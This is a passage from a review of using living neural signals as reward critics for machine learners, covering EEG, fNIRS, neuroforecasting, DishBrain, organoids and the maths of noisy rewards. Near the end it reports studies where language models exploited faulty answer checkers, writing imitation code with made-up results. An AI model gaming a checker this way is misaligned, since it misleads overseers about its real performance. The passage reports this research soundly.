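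The robot succeeded in 22% of attempts without EEG, 33% with an EEG weight of 0.1, 30% at 0.2, 37% at 0.3, 26% at 0.4 and 14% at 0.5. The standard deviations range from 32 to 45 percentage points, far larger than any gap between the EEG and no-EEG results. The researchers picked 0.3 as the best weight after seeing the scores. Average collisions rose from 2.5 without EEG to 3.0 and 3.7 at the two lowest weights and fell slightly, to 2.4, at 0.3, which only weakly supports the researchers' claim that small and moderate weights reduce collisions.

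The highest weight on the brain signal led to the fewest collisions (1.9) and the fewest successes. The team interprets this as caution and suggests that strong neural feedback could suit risky settings. A simpler explanation is that an arm that makes little progress has fewer chances to hit things. In the earlier study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results, so the two papers don't support a common rule for how heavily to weight the brain signal.

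### Reading good and bad performance from blood flow

The Tufts fNIRS programme has released its recordings, so its evidence is easier to inspect. It recruited 25 volunteers for the spacecraft, bird and robot-arm tasks introduced earlier. Volunteers could either watch the program or steer it in each task, which made six combinations. Each volunteer did three or four of these, for two to five minutes at a time.

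Santaniello and colleagues measured their classifiers by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most cases of a class with few false alarms. The score averaged 67% for telling good behaviour from bad, and 46% for telling good, poor and worst apart. Both averages are for people whose data was also used to train the classifier. The table's figures for new people are averages of the six published scores.

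| Classifier tested on | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it learned from | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The group it learned from | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| A new person | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| A new person, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The classifiers did no better than guessing on a new person. The paper reports that calibration, which meant training them further on a fifth of that person's data, raised scores by 17% for two classes and 41% for three. These are relative gains from very low starting scores, and the two-class score after calibration was only about five points above chance.

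Overlap between the training and test data may also have inflated the higher scores. Each stretch of data lasted five to seven seconds and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their content. If some went into the training set and their neighbours into the test set, the classifier was partly tested on data it had been trained on. The paper gives the proportions of the split but not whether neighbours were kept together. The same problem may affect the regression models, which predicted how far an action was from a good one. They explained about 80% of the variation for people in their training data, but for new people they explained at most 1% before calibration and 23% after. Blood flow may differ enough between people to explain the gap, but overlapping data would produce the same pattern.

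*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report on what appear to be the same recordings, gives much higher figures, with one type of classifier reaching 77% for two classes and 72% for three. It lists an imbalance between the classes as a limitation. The later paper trimmed the larger classes to balance them, which may explain part of the drop from 72% to 46%.

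The shorter report also describes the system as using the "intrinsic human reward system". The headband records from the outer prefrontal cortex, where blood flow also changes with effort and attention. Some volunteers called watching the spacecraft and the bird "boring", so a classifier could partly be detecting whether a mistake had caught their attention.

### Adding the decoded label to a learner

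In July 2026 the Tufts group took the step its first study had left out by using recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm to place a cube (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*). The people were not present while the robot learned. The robot practised by itself and, at a chosen point, also learned from the recorded actions and the labels decoded from the matching brain data. The baseline robot learned from the same recorded actions without the labels, so any difference should come from the labels.

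The group tried the label in three places. One was the reward. Another was the *action value*, the total future reward the learner expects after a particular action in a particular state. The last was the *priority*, which decides how often the learner goes back to a stored experience. In each case it replaced the original number x with:

n = (x + c × μ[ŷ]) × β

Here ŷ is the decoded class, such as "good" or "bad", and c is the decoder's confidence in it. The term μ[ŷ] is the expected value of x for actions of that class, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose good actions have an average value of 4 and bad ones an average of 1, β is 1, and the learner currently gives an action a value of 2. If the decoder outputs "good" with confidence 0.7, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.8. If it outputs "bad" with the same confidence, the new value is 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.7.

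In this formula, the brain data determine which of the two averages, 4 or 1, is used, and the confidence scales that number. The averages determine how much better a good action is than a bad one, and someone presumably has to calculate them from actions whose quality is already known. The decoder contributes little information. Its best two-class F1 score was 0.72. If this means that roughly 72% of its labels are right, each label carries about 0.14 bits of information about the action, compared with 1 bit for a perfect label. In the example, a perfect decoder would separate good from bad actions by an average of 0.7 × (4 − 1) = 2.1, while a decoder that is right 72% of the time would separate them by only 0.92.

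Adding the label to the action values worked best, either alone or in combination with the priorities and the reward. Adding it only to the priorities helped a little, and adding it only to the reward made almost no difference. The researchers suggest this is because action values influence the robot's policy most directly. The learning method may also be a reason. It reuses a failed attempt by treating the cube's final position as the goal and recalculating the reward, which may dilute anything added to the original reward.

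Santaniello and colleagues say the weak effect on reward is consistent with the 2025 robot-arm study. But the results seem to conflict, because the EEG signal in that study affected learning only through the reward, and success rose from 0 to 39%. The Tufts robot used a learning method already known to do well on its task, so an extra reward had less to improve.

To check that the gains came from the brain data, the group flipped the decoder's labels at random with increasing probability. As the noise grew, performance with action values fell towards the baseline, while performance with reward augmentation, which had produced no gain, did not change. This is reasonable evidence that the labels helped.

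This result does not show that the brain signals produced the whole gain. When half of the two-class labels are flipped, the labels no longer depend on the brain. This lowered performance to about that of the three-class decoder, at least when the recordings came from people watching the robot or from watching and steering combined. But with recordings from watching alone, the three-class decoder still beat the baseline in most conditions, so some of the improvement seems to remain without any information from the brain.

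The formula may explain this, because even a random label adds something to every recorded action, 1.75 on average in the example above. This makes all the recorded actions look better than the robot's own attempts, and about half of the actions people watched were near-optimal. The robot may therefore improve just by favouring the recorded actions. A run that added a fixed 1.75 and ignored the decoder would measure this effect.

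The labels were also less useful to a more skilled robot. They helped most when the robot received them from the start, helped somewhat when it already succeeded 20% of the time, and didn't help at higher success rates. The argument for biological critics is mostly that they could correct capable systems, but a coarse signal adds the least there. The decoder had also learned to recognise agreement with a near-optimal policy, which the paper acknowledges may differ from what the person thought.

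### Brain signals compared with choices

In all these experiments, the person could have given feedback by pressing a button instead. Xu and colleagues compared error-related potentials with manual labelling and report that the potentials were more accurate, faster and more comfortable for the user. This supports using brain signals for convenience, but the case for reading values from the brain would be stronger if the signals held information about value that is missing from people's choices.

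The best evidence for this comes from *neuroforecasting*, in which researchers scan a small group and use its average brain activity to predict what a much larger public will do. Studies found that activity in the nucleus accumbens while people heard new songs could forecast downloads two years later, and that accumbens responses to advertisements could forecast the ads' effect on demand. In a study of appeals for small loans, accumbens activity improved on a forecast from people's ratings. *When Brain Beats Behavior*, a later study of a crowdfunding website by Alexander Genevsky, Brian Knutson and their colleagues, went further and found that brain activity could replace a forecast based on behaviour.

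*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* tested, in two studies, whether forecasts of internet markets depend on how closely a laboratory group matches the market's demographics. Forecasts from the groups' choices improved when the group resembled the market, but forecasts from brain activity remained significant even when it did not.

The proposed explanation divides a choice into an early emotional response, which people tend to share, and later deliberation, which differs from person to person. For example, someone might feel drawn to a film project about penguins but not pay for it because her rent is due. Her nucleus accumbens response may match the crowd's interest better than her decision does. The result supports the claim that neural data can add to stated preferences, and suggests that brain responses from a small group might represent the preferences of a wider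 public.

However, these studies forecast further behaviour, mainly purchases, donations and downloads. An AI trained on the same signal would learn what attracts a crowd. This is closer to Berridge's "wanting" than to what people enjoy or would approve of on reflection, and companies can already measure it by counting clicks. The forecasts also average over a group of people, whereas a learner needs feedback on each action. The rival forecast came from the choices of a small laboratory group. A large, representative panel of raters would be a tougher comparison, since forecasts from choices improved as the group resembled the market more closely.

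The recording instruments also limit the method. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, which extends neuroforecasting to a restaurant chain's customers, notes that most researchers use fMRI because it can detect activity deep in the brain. A few have used EEG, for example to predict the success of film trailers, but its scalp recordings cannot isolate activity in the nucleus accumbens.

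### Language models and scans of moral judgement

Recorded brain data would matter most to the argument for biological value signals in the area of moral judgement, but the one direct attempt to use it there found no benefit. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used fMRI scans of people who had read short stories about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how wrong each act was. The researchers gave the same stories as input to four small language models, each with an extra output layer that predicted activity in 1,024 brain regions. They then adjusted each model to bring its predictions closer to the scans, hoping that it would learn something about how people reason about right and wrong.

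They tested this with everyday moral questions from ETHICS, a benchmark built on human moral judgements. The table compares models trained on ETHICS alone with models trained on both ETHICS and the scans.

| Model | Average accuracy, ETHICS only | Average accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

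Two models did slightly better with the scans and two did worse. Results varied far more between repeated runs of the same model, with RoBERTa ranging from about 50% to 92%, and some averages come from only three or four runs. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the scans did not improve accuracy.

Training did not make the models more brain-like either, as measured by how well their internal activity predicted scans they had not seen. For DeBERTa the correlation was 0.271 before any training and 0.273 after training on both sources, and for RoBERTa it fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The models predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which served as a check because moral training should make no difference there.

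The team thinks larger datasets are needed, and its biggest model had 864 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, so the result does not rule out a benefit at a larger scale. The design also limits what the study can show about value signals. Someone who reads about an accidental poisoning sees words, imagines a kitchen and perhaps blames the cook, and the scan records all of this together. The model had to predict the whole pattern, and the scan data did not mark which part reflected blame, so the training did not favour learning the judgement over learning the imagined kitchen.

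## Whether cultured neurons and brain organoids can judge anything

Rats and people already have likes and dislikes when an experiment begins, but no one has identified any in neurons grown in a dish. Cultured neurons have practical advantages, since they sit directly on the electrodes and nobody has to operate on an animal or keep a volunteer interested. Since 2022, researchers have also reported that these neurons can learn to play Pong, balance a pole and play the shooting game Doom. If a culture can learn a game, it might also be able to evaluate how well a machine plays one.

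### Connecting a culture to a game

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called DishBrain. The researchers grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells, typically about a million at a time, on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. The neurons controlled the paddle in a simple version of Pong, a game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

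The software signaled the ball's location to the culture by sending pulses through eight electrodes. The electrode it used depended on the ball's position relative to the paddle. The pulse rate rose as the ball approached, from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.

The software controlled the paddle by counting spikes in two groups of electrodes every 10 milliseconds. More activity in one group moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. The researchers fixed these groups in advance, so only location distinguished an "up" neuron from a "down" neuron. Most cultures are more active in some places than others, and this imbalance sent the paddle straight to one end, so the software also rescaled the activity of both groups towards the same rate.

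This makes a closed loop, because the culture's firing moves the paddle and the paddle affects what happens next in the game. The researchers then added feedback after each hit or miss.

The recording electrodes also pick up the pulses that the software sends. If the software counts those pulses as neural firing, the ball's position can move the paddle directly, and a dish without neurons may appear to play. Kagan and colleagues found in pilot studies that their method for excluding the pulses was failing, so they replaced it with one that discarded all motor activity whenever the software sent a stimulation command.

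### Pong with regular and random pulses

After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received pulses at random places and times for four seconds, then no pulses for four seconds, before the ball set off again in a random direction. The researchers expected the culture to change its firing in ways that avoided the random pulses.

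The researchers compared mouse and human cultures with chips containing only nutrient fluid, with cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and with a paddle driven by computer-generated noise. Across 399 sessions, only the cultures given the full game improved between the first five minutes and the next fifteen. In that later period, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than every control group. Kidney-derived cells, which produce no electrical spikes, did not improve either.

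The *t* value for the improvement was 6.15 for mouse cultures and 10.44 for human ones. If the test compared the two parts of each session, they correspond to average gains of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. These are respectable effects, but the 101 mouse sessions came from only 9 cultures and the 138 human sessions from 11. Repeated sessions with one culture are not independent, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. The human cultures also played worse than the empty chips in the first five minutes, and part of their gain was a recovery from that poor start.

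A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested the feedback itself.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Improvement during the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Brief regular pulses | Random pulses, then a new serve | Yes |
| Silent | No extra pulses | Silence, then a new serve | Not significant |
| No feedback | No extra pulses | The ball bounces and play continues | None |

The silent group did better than the no-feedback group later in the session, though not as well as the stimulus group. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures to learn, and something also had to happen when they missed. Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning between days, and the cultures seemed to start over in each session. Their use of the word "sentience" is disputed, but the learning result does not depend on it.

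### A software coach for an organoid

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a preprint from December 2024, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues gave organoids made from mouse stem cells a different problem. The controller must push a virtual cart left or right to keep the pole on it from falling. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 16 degrees.

The researchers stimulated neurons one at a time to find which ones made others fire. They then picked two neurons to receive pulses at a rate that encoded the pole's angle, and two whose firing set the force on the cart. Another 5 to 12 neurons received training pulses. If the organoid never kept the pole up for 10 seconds in its first 15-minute training cycle, the researchers chose different input and output neurons.

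The software sent the training pulses only between attempts, and only when the pole had stayed up for less time on average over the last five attempts than over the last twenty. If those averages were 9 and 12 seconds, for example, it would send a short burst of pulses to two of the training neurons. A reinforcement learning algorithm raised its estimate of how useful that pair was and chose it more often if the next attempts lasted longer, and lowered the estimate if they got shorter.

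The algorithm, not the organoid, received the reward, which was the change in balancing time. For the algorithm, the organoid was the environment, and stimulating a pair of neurons was an action. A conventional artificial learner was therefore learning how to alter a piece of tissue.

Robbins and colleagues called a cycle proficient if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted about 20.5 seconds. They took this threshold from the best results of random controllers in software. The table gives their percentages and the counts these imply.

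| Training pulses | Cycles | Proficient cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 3 | 2.3% |
| Five neurons in random order | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
| A pair chosen by the algorithm, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 21 | 22.8% |
| A pair chosen by the algorithm in every cycle | 141 | 64 | 45.4% |

The study later appeared in *Cell Reports*. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* compares a success rate of 46% for algorithm-chosen pulses with 4.5% for random ones. This overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the 46% comes from separate runs with no control cycles in between. University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, a page about the pending patent, reports the two kinds of run separately. The fairer comparison is between 22.8% and 4.4%, still a fivefold difference.

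Even this comparison changes both how many neurons are stimulated and how they are chosen. The random condition stimulated five neurons, while the algorithm stimulated two, and stimulating fewer neurons may simply disturb the organoid less. A comparison with random pairs would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the right neurons.

The published study also included a drug test, shown in the experimental overview in AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026). The learning disappeared under NBQX and APV, drugs that block the main receptors through which cortical neurons excite each other. This is good evidence that the organoid's own connections mattered, but it doesn't show exactly how. The drugs would also have blocked signals from the input neurons to the output neurons, and an organoid can't learn to balance the pole if it can't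 respond to it.

The improvement was short-lived. Organoids trained for 15 minutes and then rested for 45, and UC Santa Cruz reports that performance returned to its starting level after the rest. The preprint also reports good and bad periods that lasted for hours, but with no clear upward trend. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, Lena Smirnova, a neurobiologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls short-term memory a very good step, but long-term memory has not yet been shown.

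### How much of Doom did the neurons learn?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, posted a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes a character that clumsily walked through corridors and fired weapons, and often died. Doom is far more complicated than Pong, but the software around the neurons is also far more complicated than it was for Pong.

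The independent researcher Sean Cole wrote that software and published it with notes. In *doom-neuron*, Cole explains that an artificial neural network called the encoder takes the game as input and sets which electrodes to stimulate, how strongly and how often. A second program, the decoder, converts the neurons' spike counts into moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the encoder and, by default, the decoder too. In DishBrain, by contrast, the researchers fixed both conversions, so the software could not learn the game.

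Cole was worried about this, so he built in a check that lets an experimenter replace the spikes with random numbers or zeros and see whether the system still learns. He reports that it did not learn with either replacement, and that reward still rose when he stopped the encoder from learning, but he gives no figures for either test.

The first test shows that the signal passes through the neurons, but not that the neurons learn anything. The decoder in the video was a weighted sum of the spike counts with no constant term, so with zero spikes its output is always zero, regardless of the game. Random spikes also carry no information about the game. Both replacements therefore cut the only route from the screen to the controls. If a copper wire took the neurons' place, cutting it would make the system fail in the same way.

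Stopping the encoder from learning is a better test, because then the neurons receive the same stimulation for the same view of the game. But the decoder could still have been learning. If both programs were frozen, any further improvement would have to come from the tissue. Cole chose the simple decoder because a larger one tended to learn the game itself. According to a comment in the code, reproduced in documentation on Mintlify, the larger version learned to play even when he tested it on random spikes.

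Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, concluded that nobody had proved the neurons could carry the policy. He then ran the code without any neurons, for 451 episodes on a rented processor and 150 on a laptop (*We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz, 2026). An episode counted as a breakthrough if it scored above −600, and the worst possible score was −1,000. On the rented processor, 27% of episodes were breakthroughs with the signal intact, compared with 7% when random noise replaced it and 8% when silence did. The character never killed anything, and results depended heavily on the random starting settings.

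Buntz takes the gap as evidence that the decoder was not playing by itself, which seems right for the simplest version of that worry. But his "intact signal" also came from software, because he had no cells, so the gap appeared without any neurons. A similar gap in a live dish would be weak evidence that the neurons had learned. On the published evidence, the software did some of the learning and may have done nearly all of it.

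### From the machine to the tissue

In the rat experiment, Mahmoudi and Sanchez used neurons as the critic and a program as the actor. These three demonstrations reverse the roles.

| | Pong | Pole | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenters count as good | The paddle meets the ball | The pole stays up | Kills and armour, with little damage taken |
| What the tissue receives | Regular pulses after a hit, random ones after a miss | Pulses to selected neurons when results get worse | Pulses whose sign and strength depend on the game's reward |
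| What the tissue supplies | Movement of the paddle | Force on the cart | Spikes that a decoder turns into moves |

In every case the machine sends the value signal to the tissue. For Doom, the game software calculates the rewards for kills, damage and armour, according to the documentation on Mintlify. Cole's program can also strengthen the feedback pulses when the temporal-difference error is unexpectedly large. Researchers hope to read this error, δ, from dopamine neurons, but here a computer calculates it and sends it to the neurons.

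The goal also comes from the experimenters rather than the culture. Kagan and colleagues' theory predicts that the culture would have learned to dodge the ball if they had sent random pulses after hits and regular ones after misses. They describe the behaviour as having an "externally defined" goal. An AI developer who wanted a judgement from DishBrain would get back, at best, the rule the experimenters had put in.

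But feedback can only teach tissue that responds differently to different feedback. In DishBrain, the neurons played better when they received regular pulses after a hit and random pulses after a miss. The experimenters did not program whatever property of the neurons made this feedback work, and that property is the best candidate for a value that belongs to the culture itself.

### Do cultures prefer predictable input?

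Kagan and colleagues explain the learning with the free-energy principle, a theory developed by their co-author, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, any self-organising system that is separate from its surroundings acts to keep its *surprise* low. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p. If a pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its location has a surprise of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If pulses always come from all eight at once, the surprise is 0. The average surprise over many events is called entropy.

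A brain cannot easily calculate surprise, because it would need to know how likely its inputs were under every possible cause. The theory therefore uses *variational free energy*, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise, so lowering it limits the surprise. A system can lower free energy by improving its predictions or by acting to make its inputs more predictable. A culture cannot learn to predict random pulses, but it can avoid them by hitting the ball.

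The results from the three feedback conditions fit this account. Random pulses were the least predictable consequence of a miss and produced the most learning. Silence followed by a random serve was somewhat unpredictable and had a weaker effect. Without feedback, the ball kept moving along a predictable path after a miss, so the culture had nothing to avoid and did not improve. The researchers also found that the entropy of the neurons' firing was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses.

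But Kagan and colleagues also found that the cultures learned less from silence after a miss than from random pulses, even though silence raised the entropy of their firing more. If cultures learn to avoid whatever makes their own activity disordered, they should have learned more from silence. The researchers acknowledge that the disorder inside a culture does not match the disorder of its input, and they call the results supportive but not conclusive.

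The two kinds of feedback differed in strength and duration as well as predictability. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the regular ones, enough in theory to force cells to fire. The random stimulation also lasted forty times as long and was followed by a pause. Kagan and colleagues themselves mention a simpler mechanism. A burst of fast pulses may strengthen the connections that were active just before a hit, while scattered strong pulses may disrupt those that were active before a miss. This would preserve successful firing patterns and break up unsuccessful ones, even if the neurons did not model the game. An experiment that changed only the order of the pulses, keeping their voltage, duration and number the same, could distinguish between the two explanations.

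The pole experiment gives another reason for doubt. Stimulating five neurons in random order is less predictable than stimulating a pair that the algorithm keeps choosing. On a simple reading of the theory, the random pulses should therefore have been a stronger incentive to avoid failure, but they worked less well. The experiment used different tissue and a different task, so it does not refute the theory, but it suggests that where the pulses go can matter more than how unpredictable they are.

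Robbins and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers connected an inanimate hydrogel, a water-filled polymer, to Pong and found that it improved too. DishBrain's controls with nutrient fluid and kidney-derived cells rule out some non-neural explanations, but the gel shows that a material can get better at Pong in a feedback loop without evaluating anything, so improvement at a game is poor evidence of a preference.

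Even a real preference for predictable input would make a bad value signal. If a household robot's camera image were sent to a culture as pulses, and the robot were rewarded more when the culture's firing was more orderly, it could get the maximum reward by facing a blank wall. This is a version of the *dark-room problem*, an objection to the free-energy principle which holds that animals that minimise surprise should sit in the dark forever, yet they don't. The usual reply is that an animal's body and evolutionary history lead it to expect food, warmth and company, so an empty room would soon become surprising. That reply may work for animals, but it doesn't apply to a culture, which has no hunger to make the blank wall surprising.

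The robot's designer would not need the culture anyway, because the software generates the pulses and can calculate how predictable they are. Developers of artificial learners already use measures of surprise as an internal reward, usually to encourage exploration. The culture would add something only if what it found surprising depended on information the software lacked.

### What a judging culture would need

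In UC Santa Cruz's account, Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the pole study, says an organoid lacks dopamine, sensory experience, a body to sustain, and goals. He finds it impressive that tissue can learn without them, but they are what it lacks as a biological critic.

Of the missing parts, researchers have come closest to adding dopamine neurons. In 2023 Reumann and colleagues joined organoids that resemble the midbrain, the striatum and the cortex, so that dopamine neurons in the midbrain tissue could connect with the other two. This is roughly the pathway that carries prediction errors in animals. David Haussler, who co-led the pole study, expects that lasting improvement will probably require organoids with several of the brain regions involved in learning.

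FinalSpark, a Swiss company that gives researchers remote access to living organoids, uses light to release dopamine onto the tissue. An experimenter could replace DishBrain's pulses with this dopamine, a reward closer to what neurons receive in a brain. But the experimenter's software would control when the light switches on, so the value signal would still go from machine to tissue.

The joined organoids could in principle send a signal to a machine, since an electrode could record their dopamine neurons while the machine works. But those neurons can signal a prediction error only if they receive input about an actual reward, and an organoid has no tongue or other sense organ to provide it. The neurons may still fire spontaneously, and a decoder would still output numbers, but nobody could tell what the numbers represented.

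An organoid needs nutrients, oxygen and a steady temperature, and these needs are the closest thing it has to hunger and thirst. DishBrain's cultures did not tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing, probably because the wells warmed up and lost water. But an organoid has no circuit like the hypothalamus to detect such conditions and turn them into a teaching signal. Researchers might be able to grow one, or to imitate one by releasing dopamine whenever fresh nutrients arrive. This would be a very small version of the rat experiment, with nutrients instead of water, and a person would still decide which events led to feeding.

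The third requirement is past experience. The rat had learned that the robot arm brought water, and a person watching the same arm draws on decades of experience with objects, accidents and other people. An organoid that loses most of its training during a 45-minute rest could not accumulate such experience, and it would need retraining before every session if it were used as a critic.

An organoid with longer memory would still have to be taught what to react to. To react to a robot that stacks plates on a sleeping cat, it would need inputs that distinguish a cat from a cushion, and a past in which harm to cats had led to something bad for the organoid. Researchers would have to provide both, using many examples of harmed and unharmed cats, each paired with the right consequence. An ordinary reward model could learn from the same examples without the organoid.

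## Noise, delay and drift in a living signal

Every biological critic sometimes marks a good action as bad or a bad one as good. The rat's accumbens critic did so on 28% of steps. The harm depends more on whether these errors favour some actions over others than on how often they occur. If the errors don't favour any actions, a learner can average them out by collecting many marks, but the living tissue changes during that time.

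### Random mistakes

Take a reward r that is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and a critic that reports the wrong one with probability e, whatever the machine has done. The learner receives r with probability 1 − e and −r with probability e, so the average is:

(1 − e) × r + e × (−r) = (1 − 2e) × r

With e at 0.28, the factor is 0.44. Every action's average is multiplied by this factor, so the best action still looks best. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero and the marks contain no information. When e is above 0.5, the factor is negative and the worst action looks best.

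Random mistakes by the critic increase the number of tries needed to tell which action is better. Suppose one action succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, their true averages are 0.10 and 0. The critic shrinks this gap to 0.044, which is 0.44 of its true size, while single rewards still vary as widely as before. The number of tries needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so this critic requires about 5 times as many (1/0.44²). The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 800 tries of each action with a perfect critic and about 4,100 with this one.

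A critic's errors increase the number of tries needed much more when the machine is already good. A perfect critic gives a machine that succeeds 98% or 99% of the time almost the same mark every time, so the marks vary little and the difference is easier to detect. A critic that is wrong 28% of the time makes the marks vary much more, and telling 99% from 98% then takes about 70 times as many tries as with a perfect critic.

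Most of the recent theory comes from work on language models, because the programs that check their answers also make mistakes. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) describe a checker by Youden's index, or J, which is the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. For the critic above, J is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, the same factor as before. In their model, a learner with J above zero ends up as good as one with a perfect checker, but takes longer. At zero it drifts, and below zero bad answers take over. They trained a small language model to write Python code, and it improved or got worse as the theory predicts.

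Other experiments support this only in part. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed test results while training a model to program. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares them. When the researchers reversed the results for whole groups, scores stayed within about one percentage point of normal at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10% lowered scores by about four points, although that figure comes from two runs. A decoder that misreads one event at a time probably resembles the more harmful case, in which individual results are reversed.

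*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one model that still learned well when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions and another that collapsed at 30%. The theory predicts slower learning for both. A critic as unreliable as the rat's is therefore usable with some models but not others.

### Mistakes that favour one action

Suppose a robot can put a cup on a shelf in two ways. Method A succeeds 60% of the time, and when it fails the cup falls with a crash. Method B succeeds 50% of the time, and when it fails the cup gets a hairline crack that the person watching often misses. The critic correctly labels 72% of successes with either method, but it labels 28% of A's failures and 50% of B's failures as successes.

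| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.20 | 0 |
| Tries that succeed and count as successes | 0.6 × 0.72 = 43.2% | 0.5 × 0.72 = 36% |
| Tries that fail and count as successes | 0.4 × 0.28 = 11.2% | 0.5 × 0.50 = 25% |
| All tries that count as successes | 54.4% | 61% |
| Average measured reward | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The learner chooses B, and more tries make it more certain of that choice. J is positive for both methods, at 0.44 and 0.22, so a positive J does not guarantee the right choice when the error rates differ between actions. B scores higher than A once the critic misreads more than about 37% of B's failures. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) includes errors of this kind in its model of noisy rewards, because they can change which policy is best.

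In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a program that checked language models' arithmetic. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models learned to avoid that format and nearly caught up. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", scores levelled off too low. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models began to write imitation code with made-up results, and their scores collapsed. Gupta and Joshi give a final score of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a checker without faults. Egashira and colleagues found that collapse can follow even when the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the outcome.

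When living tissue acts as the critic, scoring a failure as a success is probably more harmful than missing a success. A decoder's designer can usually trade one error for the other by changing how strong a response must be to count as "good", and should normally accept more missed successes to let fewer failures through.

If the error rates are known, arithmetic can undo their effect on the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) constructs a corrected reward from known error rates. For simple successes and failures, the correction amounts to:

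true success rate = (q − f) / (t − f)

Here q is the share of tries that the critic marks as successes, t is the share of real successes it marks correctly, and f is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. For A this gives (0.544 − 0.28) / 0.44 = 0.6, and for B it gives (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.22 = 0.5, both correct.

But the calculation needs a separate rate f for each method. If an engineer measures one overall rate and applies it to both, the formula changes both scores in the same way and B stays ahead. The correction doesn't save time either, because it increases the scatter in the scores along with the gap between them.

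Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, offer a version that needs only the rate of missed successes, which they estimate during training through an appeals procedure. This does not help with the cup, where the problem is overlooked failures. To find those failures, someone would have to inspect cups that the critic had already approved.

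### The critic's accuracy as a ceiling

Prins, Sanchez and Prasad (2014), in *A confidence metric for using neurobiological feedback in actor-critic reinforcement learning*, studied how much an unreliable critic impairs learning in a brain-machine interface. Their actor converted motor cortex activity, either simulated or recorded from a marmoset over 97 trials, into one of two movements. The researchers simulated the critic in both cases, varied its accuracy from 50 to 100%, and ran each test 1,000 times. One version of the actor learned from all of the critic's feedback, and the other learned only from feedback considered reliable.

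| | Learns from every mark | Learns only from trusted marks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated neurons, 50% critic | 50% correct | 70% correct |
| Simulated neurons, 90% critic | 87% | 92% |
| Marmoset recordings, 50% critic | 50% | 63% |
| Marmoset recordings, 90% critic | 77% | 83% |

The actor that learned from every mark never did better than its critic, and mostly did worse. The other actor reached 70% with a critic that was right only half the time. In a task with two choices, no method could learn from such a critic, because its marks would be random.

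The actor could learn because the simulation knew which marks were correct and told it to ignore the rest. In effect, it had a perfect critic that gave marks on half of the trials. (The published formula would still change the actor a little after an ignored mark, so the simulation presumably skipped those updates.)

A real system would have to estimate which marks to trust. Prins and colleagues suggest using each reading's distance from the decoder's boundary between "good" and "bad", and ignoring readings close to it. They acknowledge that this does not catch high-confidence mistakes. The cracked cup would cause such mistakes, because someone who has not noticed the crack reacts as she would to a success, so the decoder would label the cup "good" with high confidence. The results with trusted marks therefore show what a perfect measure of confidence would achieve, and a real one would do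 less well.

The ceiling on the first actor comes from how it learns. Suppose an even simpler actor repeats its choice after a good mark and switches after a bad one, and its critic is right 72% of the time. The actor then keeps a right choice 72% of the time and switches from a wrong choice to the right one 72% of the time, so its next choice is right 72% of the time no matter how long training lasts.

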